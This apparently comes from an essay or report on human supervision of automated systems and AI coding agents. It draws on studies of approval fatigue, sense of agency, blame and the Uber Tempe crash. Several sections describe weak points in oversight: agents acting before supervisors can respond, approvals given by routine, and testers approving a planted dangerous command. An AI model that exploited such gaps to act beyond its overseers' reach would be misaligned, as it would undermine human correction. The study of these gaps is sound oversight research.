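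His account also shows that the judgement of agency can persist when agents do nearly all of the detailed work. He says "I rewrote Bun in Rust", although the agents wrote the code. He chose the goal, the method and the rules, so this is consistent with Didion and colleagues' finding that people claim outcomes they have specified. However, this is one engineer's description of his own success, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the agents he used. A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the new program can be compared with the original.

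### Readable but too late

A supervisor may fail to follow a group of agents because she can't read their records, or because the agents have moved on by the time she has read them. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem representation mismatch and the second temporal mismatch. Relic is a system in which AI agents develop software together and turn recurring problems into working rules. Most of the paper tests the agents without people, but an appendix describes attempts to include a person.

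At first, the person joined the agents as another member. The agents kept detailed records of tasks, reviews, rules and evidence. These worked well for the agents, but the person had to work out what was blocked and who was dealing with it. If the person asked why something was blocked, the agents did not necessarily stop working, and one of them could resolve it before the person had finished thinking about it.

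Du and colleagues then added a "secretary", an agent that worked on the person's behalf. In one version, it helped with delegated tasks, but the person still had to handle most of the internal records. In another, it summarised the work, flagged the decisions that needed a person, and supplied the evidence on request. Four people tried both versions and found the second easier to follow.

They still had trouble keeping up. The agents kept working while they read the summaries or considered what to do, and sometimes resolved an item before getting an answer. A clear summary helps a supervisor understand a problem faster, but she still has no control over the outcome if the time to respond runs out while she is deciding. The analyst with the forty isolated computers has the same problem.

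Pausing the agents gives the person time to decide but slows them to human speed. One option Du and colleagues suggest is to pause only before irreversible actions and let other work continue. If an agent asks for permission after an irreversible step, the supervisor has nothing left to decide, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

The evidence for the two mismatches is very limited. It comes from four testers, all members of the author team, although none had helped design or build Relic or the two interfaces. Du and colleagues report what the testers observed, but they didn't measure how long decisions took or how often an agent acted first. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, because a better summary can address a representation mismatch but can't remove a temporal one.

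### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

When Anthropic collected its data on agent autonomy, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

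Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. If so, people who approve fewer steps may have kept their agency and given up only the decisions that hardly mattered.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's August post. A plan can shape many later actions, so rejecting one may give a user more control than refusing a single action. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. It counts setting limits on what a system may do, before or between runs, as a form of oversight.

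The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Anthropic counts them per turn and acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If their turns are longer, they could interrupt more often per turn but less often per minute. Someone who approves each action can also correct the agent by refusing, so interruptions may partly replace refusals once users stop approving each action. People who complete 750 sessions may also have always worked differently from those who gave up early.

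There is better evidence that approving individual actions gives people little control. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but the figures don't include a count of false alarms, so they can't show whether the testers had stopped reading or had become less willing to object. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces most approvals. But even if developers working on their own code did several times better, they would still miss many dangerous commands, so they may lose little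 actual control when they stop approving each command.

Supervisors do not necessarily interrupt agents at the right moments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but these checks often did not produce the evidence needed to expose a defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A person can therefore actively check the work and feel sure of it without supervising it effectively.

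An agent can also stop to ask a question, which helps a supervisor with too many agents to watch. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But the supervisor gets this chance to intervene only if the agent detects that it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Skilled supervision is a plausible explanation when an experienced developer runs one or two agents on easy-to-test code. It is less convincing when someone runs a dozen, because she can't interrupt a mistake she has no time to notice. Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases. The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) don't settle the matter either, because the 17 developers gave their agents fairly small tasks and could often check the finished work instead of monitoring it live.

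## Do people who feel less in control intervene less?

Some researchers suspect that automation makes people intervene less by weakening their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control. People would then pay less attention to what happens, feel less responsible for it, and fail to act when they should. There is plenty of evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency, and some that this reduces attention and feelings of responsibility. The evidence that people then fail to act is weak, and in several experiments people who felt less in control acted just as early or earlier.

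### Feeling in control and being in control

The feeling of control and actual control can combine in four ways.

| | Has actual control | Lacks actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels in control** | A driver steering along an empty road | A reviewer approving 40 proposals an hour, too fast to find a bad one |
| **Does not feel in control** | The survey operator in his seventh hour, with a button that still works | The analyst who realises that the software isolated forty computers before she had read the first alert |

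The reviewer's position is dangerous because her feeling of control hides the problem. She sees no reason to ask for help or slow the system down, and her employer still counts her as a safeguard. The survey operator may not use the control he has, and if the claimed chain is right, that is partly because he doesn't feel much in control.

The analyst is right to feel that she lacks control, which at least gives her a reason to change her rule. Her lack of control may also be harmless. Lift passengers don't control the brakes, but they are safe because the brakes work without them. Lack of control becomes dangerous when a company relies on someone in the analyst's position to catch mistakes in time. The driver is usually the safest of the four, although she can still steer badly.

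A stronger feeling of control might help the survey operator, but it would only make the reviewer's problem harder to see.

### The case for the chain

To support a link between feeling in control and intervening, Pagliari and colleagues cite research in which people monitored events they controlled but paid little attention to events they didn't. They also cite work in which people remembered things better when they felt agency over them. They link a weaker sense of agency to smaller brain responses to the results of actions, and suggest that losing it could be a form of moral disengagement.

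One of their examples, a study of emergency braking, comes closer to measuring intervention. Drivers took significantly longer to brake when they were using cruise control than when they controlled their speed themselves. The delay may have nothing to do with how much in control the drivers felt, because a driver using cruise control can rest her foot away from the pedals and has less reason to watch her speed.

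Most of the evidence can't show whether feeling less in control makes people intervene less, because automation also changes what they do, what they know and how busy they are. To test this, an experimenter has to change how much control people feel they have while leaving their actual control alone, and then count how often they fail to act.

### When someone else could act

Psychologists have come closest to testing this by studying people who have a partner or are in a group. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible when others could also act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. *Social Agency as a continuum*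 lists other effects of diffusion, including less effort in group tasks and more aggression and risk-taking, and suggests that a reduced sense of agency may explain them.

*Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2016) measured people's sense of agency and brain activity when another person could have acted in their place. Participants felt less agency over the results of their own actions, even though it was always obvious who had caused each result. Their feedback-related negativity, an electrical brain response to learning how an action turned out, was also smaller. Beyer and colleagues interpret this as weaker monitoring of outcomes.

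This is the best evidence for the middle link in the chain, but it concerns a different kind of monitoring from the kind a supervisor needs. The brain response came after participants had acted, when they saw the result, whereas the survey operator has to notice a leak before he acts.

Some of the team tested the idea again with participants in a brain scanner. In Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin and could press a button to stop it. They lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, with smaller losses the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. In half of the 60 rounds, they believed that another player could stop the balloon instead, in which case they would lose nothing. The other player was a computer program.

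The 20 people analysed rated their control about half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 8, when the other player could have acted but hadn't. The researchers thought that wondering what the other player would do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that this difficulty weakens the sense of agency. Brain scans partly support this explanation. Two regions involved in thinking about other people's minds, the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction, were more active in the shared rounds. The precuneus was also more active when people reported less control, but activity in the temporo-parietal junction was unrelated to the ratings.

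In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 participants claimed more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but the difference was no larger in pairs or groups than when they acted alone. This is evidence against another possible reason people rate their control lower when acting with others, which is to excuse bad results.

Beyer and colleagues compared sense-of-agency ratings only from rounds in which participants had stopped the balloon themselves, so the ratings can't show whether people who feel less in control fail to act.

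### Waiting for the robot

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues replaced the other player with Cozmo, a small robot that sat across the table and could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. Thirty people played 60 rounds alone and 60 with the robot. Losses followed the same pattern as before, so participants lost nothing when the robot stopped the balloon.

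The loss of felt control that Le and colleagues mention was reliable but small. Participants rated their feeling of control at an average of 6.50 out of 8 when alone and 6.23 with the robot, a drop of about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. When they stopped the balloon themselves, they stopped it at about the same size in both conditions.

In a second experiment, 30 other people played with an air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon reached the pin. They stopped the balloon earlier with the faulty pump, but their ratings hardly changed (5.82 with a working pump and 5.72 with the faulty one). Beside the robot, people had felt less in control but had not changed when they stopped the balloon. If feeling less in control affected when people stopped the balloon, the two should have changed together.

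Burst balloons are better evidence of inaction than successful stops, though, and they suggest a different conclusion. The robot was set to act in only 36 of the 60 shared rounds, and only after 90% of the balloon's inflation. In the shared rounds, 14.3% of balloons burst, compared with 20.8% when people played alone. If the robot always succeeded when it tried, all of those shared-round bursts came from the 24 rounds in which it did nothing, which means the balloon burst in about 36% of them, well above the rate for people alone.

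The same calculation gives about 14% for the faulty pump and 11% for the working one. In a third experiment, with 26 people analysed, it gives about 19% with the robot, 20% with a human partner, and 8 or 9% alone. The rise in bursts therefore seems to have been much larger with the partners that lowered people's sense of agency than with the faulty pump, which didn't lower it.

This may be the best hint in these experiments that feeling less in control goes with failing to act, but Ciardo and colleagues didn't run this analysis, and it rests on an uncertain assumption. The robot received its commands over wi-fi and responded late, and the human partner had to react to a prompt through headphones, so some balloons may have burst while the partner was trying to stop them. That wouldn't happen with a pump that the software switched off. Even if people did wait for the robot, they had a good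 reason to, since they lost nothing when it stopped a balloon. They might have waited just as long while feeling fully in control.

### Less control and earlier stops

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) measured automation, the sense of agency and behaviour together. Its balloon task offered gains instead of losses. Each pump earned the participant 0.01 yuan, and a burst wiped out that balloon's earnings.

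In the first experiment, 55 students inflated some balloons by pressing a key for every pump and let a computer inflate others. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.55). This experiment didn't measure how much control the students felt.

The second experiment resembles supervision more closely. Once inflation began, the computer added a pump every tenth of a second, and all the 43 participants could do was stop it. Chen and Zhang varied how inflation began. Participants chose when to start and which key to press, the computer chose the key, the computer chose both the key and the time, or the balloon started by itself. Average ratings of control fell steadily across these four conditions, from 5.1 out of 7 with free choice to 3.8 when the balloon started by itself.

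Participants stopped the balloon after 20.5 pumps, on average, when it started by itself, and after 21.7 when the computer chose only the key. Chen and Zhang describe the earlier stop as less risk-taking, but it also means that the people who felt less in control intervened sooner. At ten pumps a second, the difference of 1.2 pumps is only about an eighth of a second.

The study's design can't support the paper's claim that the sense of agency completely explains the effect of the level of automation on risk-taking. Participants rated their control after each round, when they already knew how it had gone, and someone who had just let a balloon grow and earned more might feel more in control for that reason. Ciardo and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings after smaller losses. The free-choice condition also fits the theory poorly, because participants felt most in control there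 but didn't let the balloon grow significantly larger than in the other conditions.

In the third experiment, a warning sometimes appeared when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. The 51 participants knew whether the chance of a warning was 20, 50 or 80%. When it was 80%, they felt slightly more in control than when it was 20% (3.9 compared with 3.5) and waited longer (37.4 pumps compared with 32.5). Waiting for a likely warning made sense even without a stronger sense of agency, because participants could then judge roughly how much further they could go.

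These results show that feeling less in control can go with caution as well as with passivity. They don't show that a weak sense of agency makes people better supervisors. Someone who stops every balloon early earns less, and a survey operator who surfaced his vehicle at every small disturbance would never finish the map.

### Drivers who had to take over

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents' sense of agency had no significant effect on their intention to take over if something went wrong, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car.

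This is only moderate evidence against the chain, because a driver can intend to take over and then miss the moment. The link between trust and awareness suggests how that could happen. A non-significant result also doesn't prove there is no effect.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured what 24 people did in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept a constant 50 km/h on a rural road while overtaking slower traffic, and participants had no pedals. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as though it had failed to detect him, and would hit him if the driver did nothing.

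Each participant made four drives with each of two kinds of automation. With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and then gave way entirely. After each drive, participants rated several statements from 1 to 10, including one about whether they had enough control.

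George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to give higher ratings of control (a slope of 0.24, with *p* = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The number of times drivers took over was unrelated to any of the ratings.

The slope could be a fluke, because it was one of fifteen predicted links between ratings and behaviour. At the usual 5% threshold, fifteen tests would produce at least one false positive more often than not, even if none of the links existed. The comparison between the two kinds of automation also suggests the opposite, since drivers reacted sooner and tended to rate their control higher with shared control. But the researchers timed reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

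Complacency could explain why drivers who felt more in control reacted later, but George and colleagues doubt this because of the comparison between modes. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control than a small, early one. This is plausible because participants rated their control after the drive. If they are right, a supervisor who has a near miss could feel more in control than a supervisor who acts early enough to prevent one.

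Each drive lasted under two minutes and included a failure, and the researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a driver has gone months without a failure. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary for a different reason: their participants were few and similar to one another.

### Three reasons for not acting

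Suppose the survey operator's vehicle begins to tilt and he does nothing. An observer could not tell which of three possible reasons explains this. He may not have noticed the tilt. He may have noticed but believe the vehicle is already lost, so pressing the button would be useless. Or he may believe that bringing the vehicle up is someone else's job, perhaps because an engineer on shore sees the same data or because the vehicle has its own emergency system.

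These reasons for not acting relate differently to the sense of agency. If he believes that action is useless, he is close to judging that he lacks control, so a rating scale should detect it. If he believes that it's someone else's job, he can still feel completely in control, because he can know that the button would work and leave it to the engineer. If he hasn't noticed the tilt, he may rate his control as high simply because he doesn't know that anything is wrong. A study that correlates ratings of control with failures to act therefore mixes cases in which the ratings should be low with cases in which they could be high. That may be part of the reason the results are so inconsistent.

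In a 2018 experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it came to an obstacle that it wouldn't avoid. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had seen it and could have braked or steered. Victor and colleagues concluded that looking at the danger is not enough, and that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. The drivers who crashed seem to have relied on the car to avoid the obstacle.

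Comments by participants in the simulator study suggest how this can happen. One felt less responsible when the car could complete the manoeuvre alone, even though they could still intervene. Another felt less responsible when physically disengaged from the steering wheel. In contrast, one participant felt more responsible because they distrusted the system, which was new and unproven. A reliable machine can therefore make people feel less responsible even when they still believe they can intervene.

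People can also notice a fault, believe they can fix it, accept that it's their job, and still hold back because intervening could have bad consequences for them.

### Learned helplessness

Psychologists have long studied the belief that action is useless, which they call learned helplessness. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks in a harness. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Others received shocks of the same length but could not stop them. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials, compared with none of the eight that had been able to stop them.

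Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and still expected this in a situation where it was false. In 1974, Donald Hiroto found a similar pattern in students exposed to loud noise. Those who had been unable to stop the noise were later worse at stopping it when they could. Students also did worse if Hiroto told them that success in the later task depended on chance instead of skill.

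In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. They now think that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. In rats, prolonged uncontrollable shock activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity and anxiety. If a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. When experimenters blocked that part of the cortex, rats that had been able to stop the shocks later behaved as though they hadn't. When experimenters activated it during shocks that rats couldn't stop, the rats didn't become passive. Earlier experience of control also protected rats from the effects of later uncontrollable shocks.

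Neither version of the theory fits the survey operator well. Both concern long, unpleasant events that an animal can't stop, while his watch is only dull. The revised theory suggests that practice matters more, because it implies that people need to experience control and not just avoid losing it. An operator who has been told that the button works but has never surfaced the vehicle himself lacks that experience. But extending the theory from shocked rats to a bored operator is speculative. A trained operator has also usually stopped the machine many times in a simulator, and on the revised theory that practice should help protect him.

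The theory is more plausible for someone supervising a fast system. If the analyst tries to correct the software every morning and is always too late, she has the repeated, stressful failures the theory describes. If she gave up only on corrections that really are too late, she would be judging her situation accurately. It would be learned helplessness if she also stopped trying when she had time to act, for instance when the software waited an hour for her permission to erase a computer.

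A researcher could test for helplessness by letting trained supervisors fail repeatedly to stop a system too fast for them, then giving them a slower one they could stop. The experiments on automation described above didn't do this, so they can't rule out helplessness in supervisors who have often tried and failed to intervene. But helplessness is unlikely to explain why an operator who has never needed to intervene fails to do so.

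## Does fear of blame keep people from intervening?

People who supervise a machine may hold back because they expect more blame for stopping it needlessly than for letting it fail. If they expect the opposite, the same fear can make them intervene too often. Researchers have fairly good evidence about whom observers blame after an accident, but they know much less about how much supervisors fear that blame and whether the fear changes what they do.

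### A threshold for intervening

Suppose the survey operator sees an odd reading and has to decide whether to surface the vehicle. A correct choice costs nothing. Surfacing a healthy vehicle costs $N$ in lost survey time, and leaving a faulty one under water costs $F$. If $p$ is the probability of a fault, surfacing has an expected cost of $(1-p)N$ and waiting has an expected cost of $pF$. He should therefore surface the vehicle when

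$$p > \frac{N}{N+F}$$

If $N$ is 1 and $F$ is 19, the threshold is 5%. He is right to surface when the probability is just above that, even though about 19 out of 20 such decisions turn out to be needless.

He may care more about how much he would personally be blamed for each mistake. If he surfaces the vehicle for nothing, everyone on the ship will know he pressed the button. If it floods, some people may blame the manufacturer instead. Suppose the blame for a needless intervention weighs 3 and the blame for a missed fault weighs 7. Missing a fault is still worse for him, but his threshold for surfacing the vehicle is now a 30% chance of a fault.

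At a probability of 15%, the expected cost to the company is 2.85 if he waits and 0.85 if he surfaces. His own expected blame is 1.05 for waiting and 2.55 for surfacing, so he waits. He makes the same mistake at any probability between 5% and 30%. If he adds the company's costs to his own blame on the same scale, his threshold for surfacing falls to about 13%, which is still above the correct 5%.

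On a slow system, a high threshold for intervening mostly causes delay. If new readings raise the probability of a fault by one percentage point a minute, an operator whose threshold is 25 points too high acts 25 minutes late, and that delay may be longer than the response window.

Blame can also lower the threshold for intervening too far. If the company forgives false alarms but dismisses anyone who loses a vehicle, the operator might give a false alarm a weight of 1 and a loss a weight of 99. He would then surface the vehicle at probabilities between 1% and 5%, even though he should leave it alone in that range.

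| What the operator weighs | Needless intervention | Missed fault | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's costs | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| His own blame, with needless interventions judged harshly | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| His own blame, with needless interventions forgiven | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The model applies only to people who have noticed a possible fault and see the decision as theirs. It doesn't explain inaction caused by the vigilance decrement or diffusion of responsibility.

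### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

One reason to expect a high threshold for intervening is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from a failure to act. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, participants imagined a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill some. A vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but on average participants would tolerate only about 5 deaths in 10,000.

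That study measured people's own hypothetical choices. A year later, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron studied how people judge others. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make him ill. He either recommends the dish or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants tended to judge the recommendation as worse, although the player's intention and the result were the same.

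Other researchers replicated the tennis result in 2020. The vaccine result is more doubtful, because in 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb asked the questions differently and found little sign of the bias.

Omission bias may be weaker for supervisors than the vaccine and tennis studies suggest, because neither study is about someone whose job is to act. Jonathan Haidt and Baron found in 1996 that people excuse omissions less when the person had a special responsibility, such as a position of authority. A supervisor who fails to stop a runaway machine has failed at his job, so people may excuse him less than they would a stranger.

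### Blame shared with a machine

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of a study published in a journal in 2020, measured how observers judge drivers who share control with a machine. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. In the cars with shared control, a primary driver drove while a secondary driver monitored and could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing.

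After a bad intervention, participants put most of the blame on whichever driver had intervened, person or machine. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, they blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study and 13 in the second. The difference came from lower blame for the machine, since a machine that drove the car got an average blame rating of 57 when a person was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was. Participants thought people and machines were equally competent, so beliefs about ability don't explain the difference. In a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference disappeared.

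The regression results imply a blame rating of about 86 for a human monitor who swerved into the pedestrian and 75 for one who failed to swerve away. In the second study, the ratings were about 83 and 70. Observers blamed the monitor who did nothing somewhat less, but still heavily. Part of the gap may exist only because a second driver was also at fault when the monitor failed to intervene.

These results are evidence against the idea that a supervisor can escape blame by leaving things to the machine. They don't show how to weigh the survey operator's options, because a bad intervention in these stories kills someone, while a bad intervention by the operator would waste an afternoon. The ratings also came from observers with nothing at stake, so they measure blame rather than fear of blame.

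### Doctors who overrule a machine

In a similar 2021 experiment on legal liability in medicine, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was either standard or unusual, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged a doctor who followed standard advice more leniently than one who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, they did not judge a doctor more leniently for rejecting it and giving standard care.

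A doctor who wants to avoid liability should therefore accept the machine's advice when it agrees with normal practice. Many supervisors have the same reason not to intervene, because overruling a machine that is carrying on as usual means departing from normal practice.

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, not a significant difference. The share rose to 73% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but fell back to about half when the researchers also told participants how often the AI's alarms were false.

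People who miss a fault thus face much more blame if they ignored a warning about it. In the threshold model, this increases the weight of a missed fault and lowers the threshold, so radiologists might follow up too many of the AI's alarms. Both experiments suggest an incentive to agree with the machine, which can make someone too passive when it is silent and too active when it raises an alarm. Both measured lay people's verdicts, but neither tested whether doctors expect such verdicts or treat patients differently because of them.

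### What people do when they might be blamed

Doctors report acting out of fear of liability. In a 2005 study, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Nearly all of these ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. 42% had also restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients. Fear of blame seems to have led doctors to do too much in some situations and too little in others. However, the doctors were describing their own behaviour during a local insurance crisis, and those who objected to malpractice law had a reason to exaggerate.

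Pilots' decisions about landing are better evidence of behaviour. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Airline rules then generally require pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation, reported in 2017 that pilots went around after only about 3% of unstable approaches.

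Fear of blame is only one possible cause of this failure to intervene. The foundation also pointed to an industry norm of accepting unstable landings, rules that pilots considered unrealistic, and managers who didn't know how often pilots broke them. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots may consider the risk of an accident acceptable. Go-arounds also carry risk. About one in ten reports of go-arounds describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as running low on fuel.

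Being accountable for a decision can also make people supervise better. In a simulated flight experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This behavioural evidence goes against the claim that accountability makes people passive. However, participants risked only an awkward conversation, while pilots and doctors can lose their careers.

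### How much did the person determine?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from cases including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

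To call someone a moral crumple zone, we need some idea of how much they determined the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. They define the person's share of responsibility as

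$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is what the whole system ends up doing, $Y$ is the machine's classification, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the action, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the classification. In their model, only the person can be the source of that remaining uncertainty.

Suppose software recommends approving half of all proposals and rejecting the other half. A reviewer who always agrees has a share of zero, because the recommendation predicts every decision. A reviewer who agrees with 99% of each kind of recommendation has a share of about 8%, and one who agrees with 95% of each has a share of about 29%.

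Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon that classifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed the operator combines her own information with the machine's in the best possible way. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. She can still overrule every recommendation, but she rarely has a good reason to. If both are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60% when their ability is high and between 60% and 80% when it is low.

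The operator's share rises if she and the designers weigh mistakes very differently. With a machine three times as good as she is, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when her criterion is more than ten times stricter or looser than the machine's. Blame could cause such a difference. Moving from a 5% to a 30% threshold makes the survey operator's criterion about eight times as strict, so his share could rise because fear was making his decisions worse.

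A high score does not mean that supervision is good, because someone who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. The measure also leaves out time, so it overrates a supervisor who was too slow to overrule the machine. It is more useful for exposing cases in which a company says someone is in control although their decisions hardly affect what happens.

How responsible people feel seems to depend partly on how much they contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which participants felt more responsible when their share of responsibility under the model was larger. In one analysis, their actual contribution accounted for about half of this effect. If supervisors react the same way, holding them fully responsible for a machine they barely influence is unlikely to make them feel fully responsible. Douer and Meyer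 expect that such people may lose motivation, or interfere more than they should to feel involved.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

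Vasquez was doing slow, repetitive work. She had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. Until the previous autumn, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance, on the road where the crash later happened, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death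 by a fully autonomous car*).

The safety driver looked down for the last time about six seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

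The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, without alerting Vasquez. She looked up with about a second left. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In effect, it set a high threshold for the machine to act and relied on the person to catch what the machine missed. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10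 miles an hour in the other three.

Vasquez also had actual control, although she did not use it in time. She had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. That is about twice the average takeover time in the large meta-analysis of driving studies. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

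The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with complacency. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed hers. Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and said that Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, contributed to the crash.

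The legal consequences were much less widely shared. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said a crash was certain once Uber left her without a second employee.

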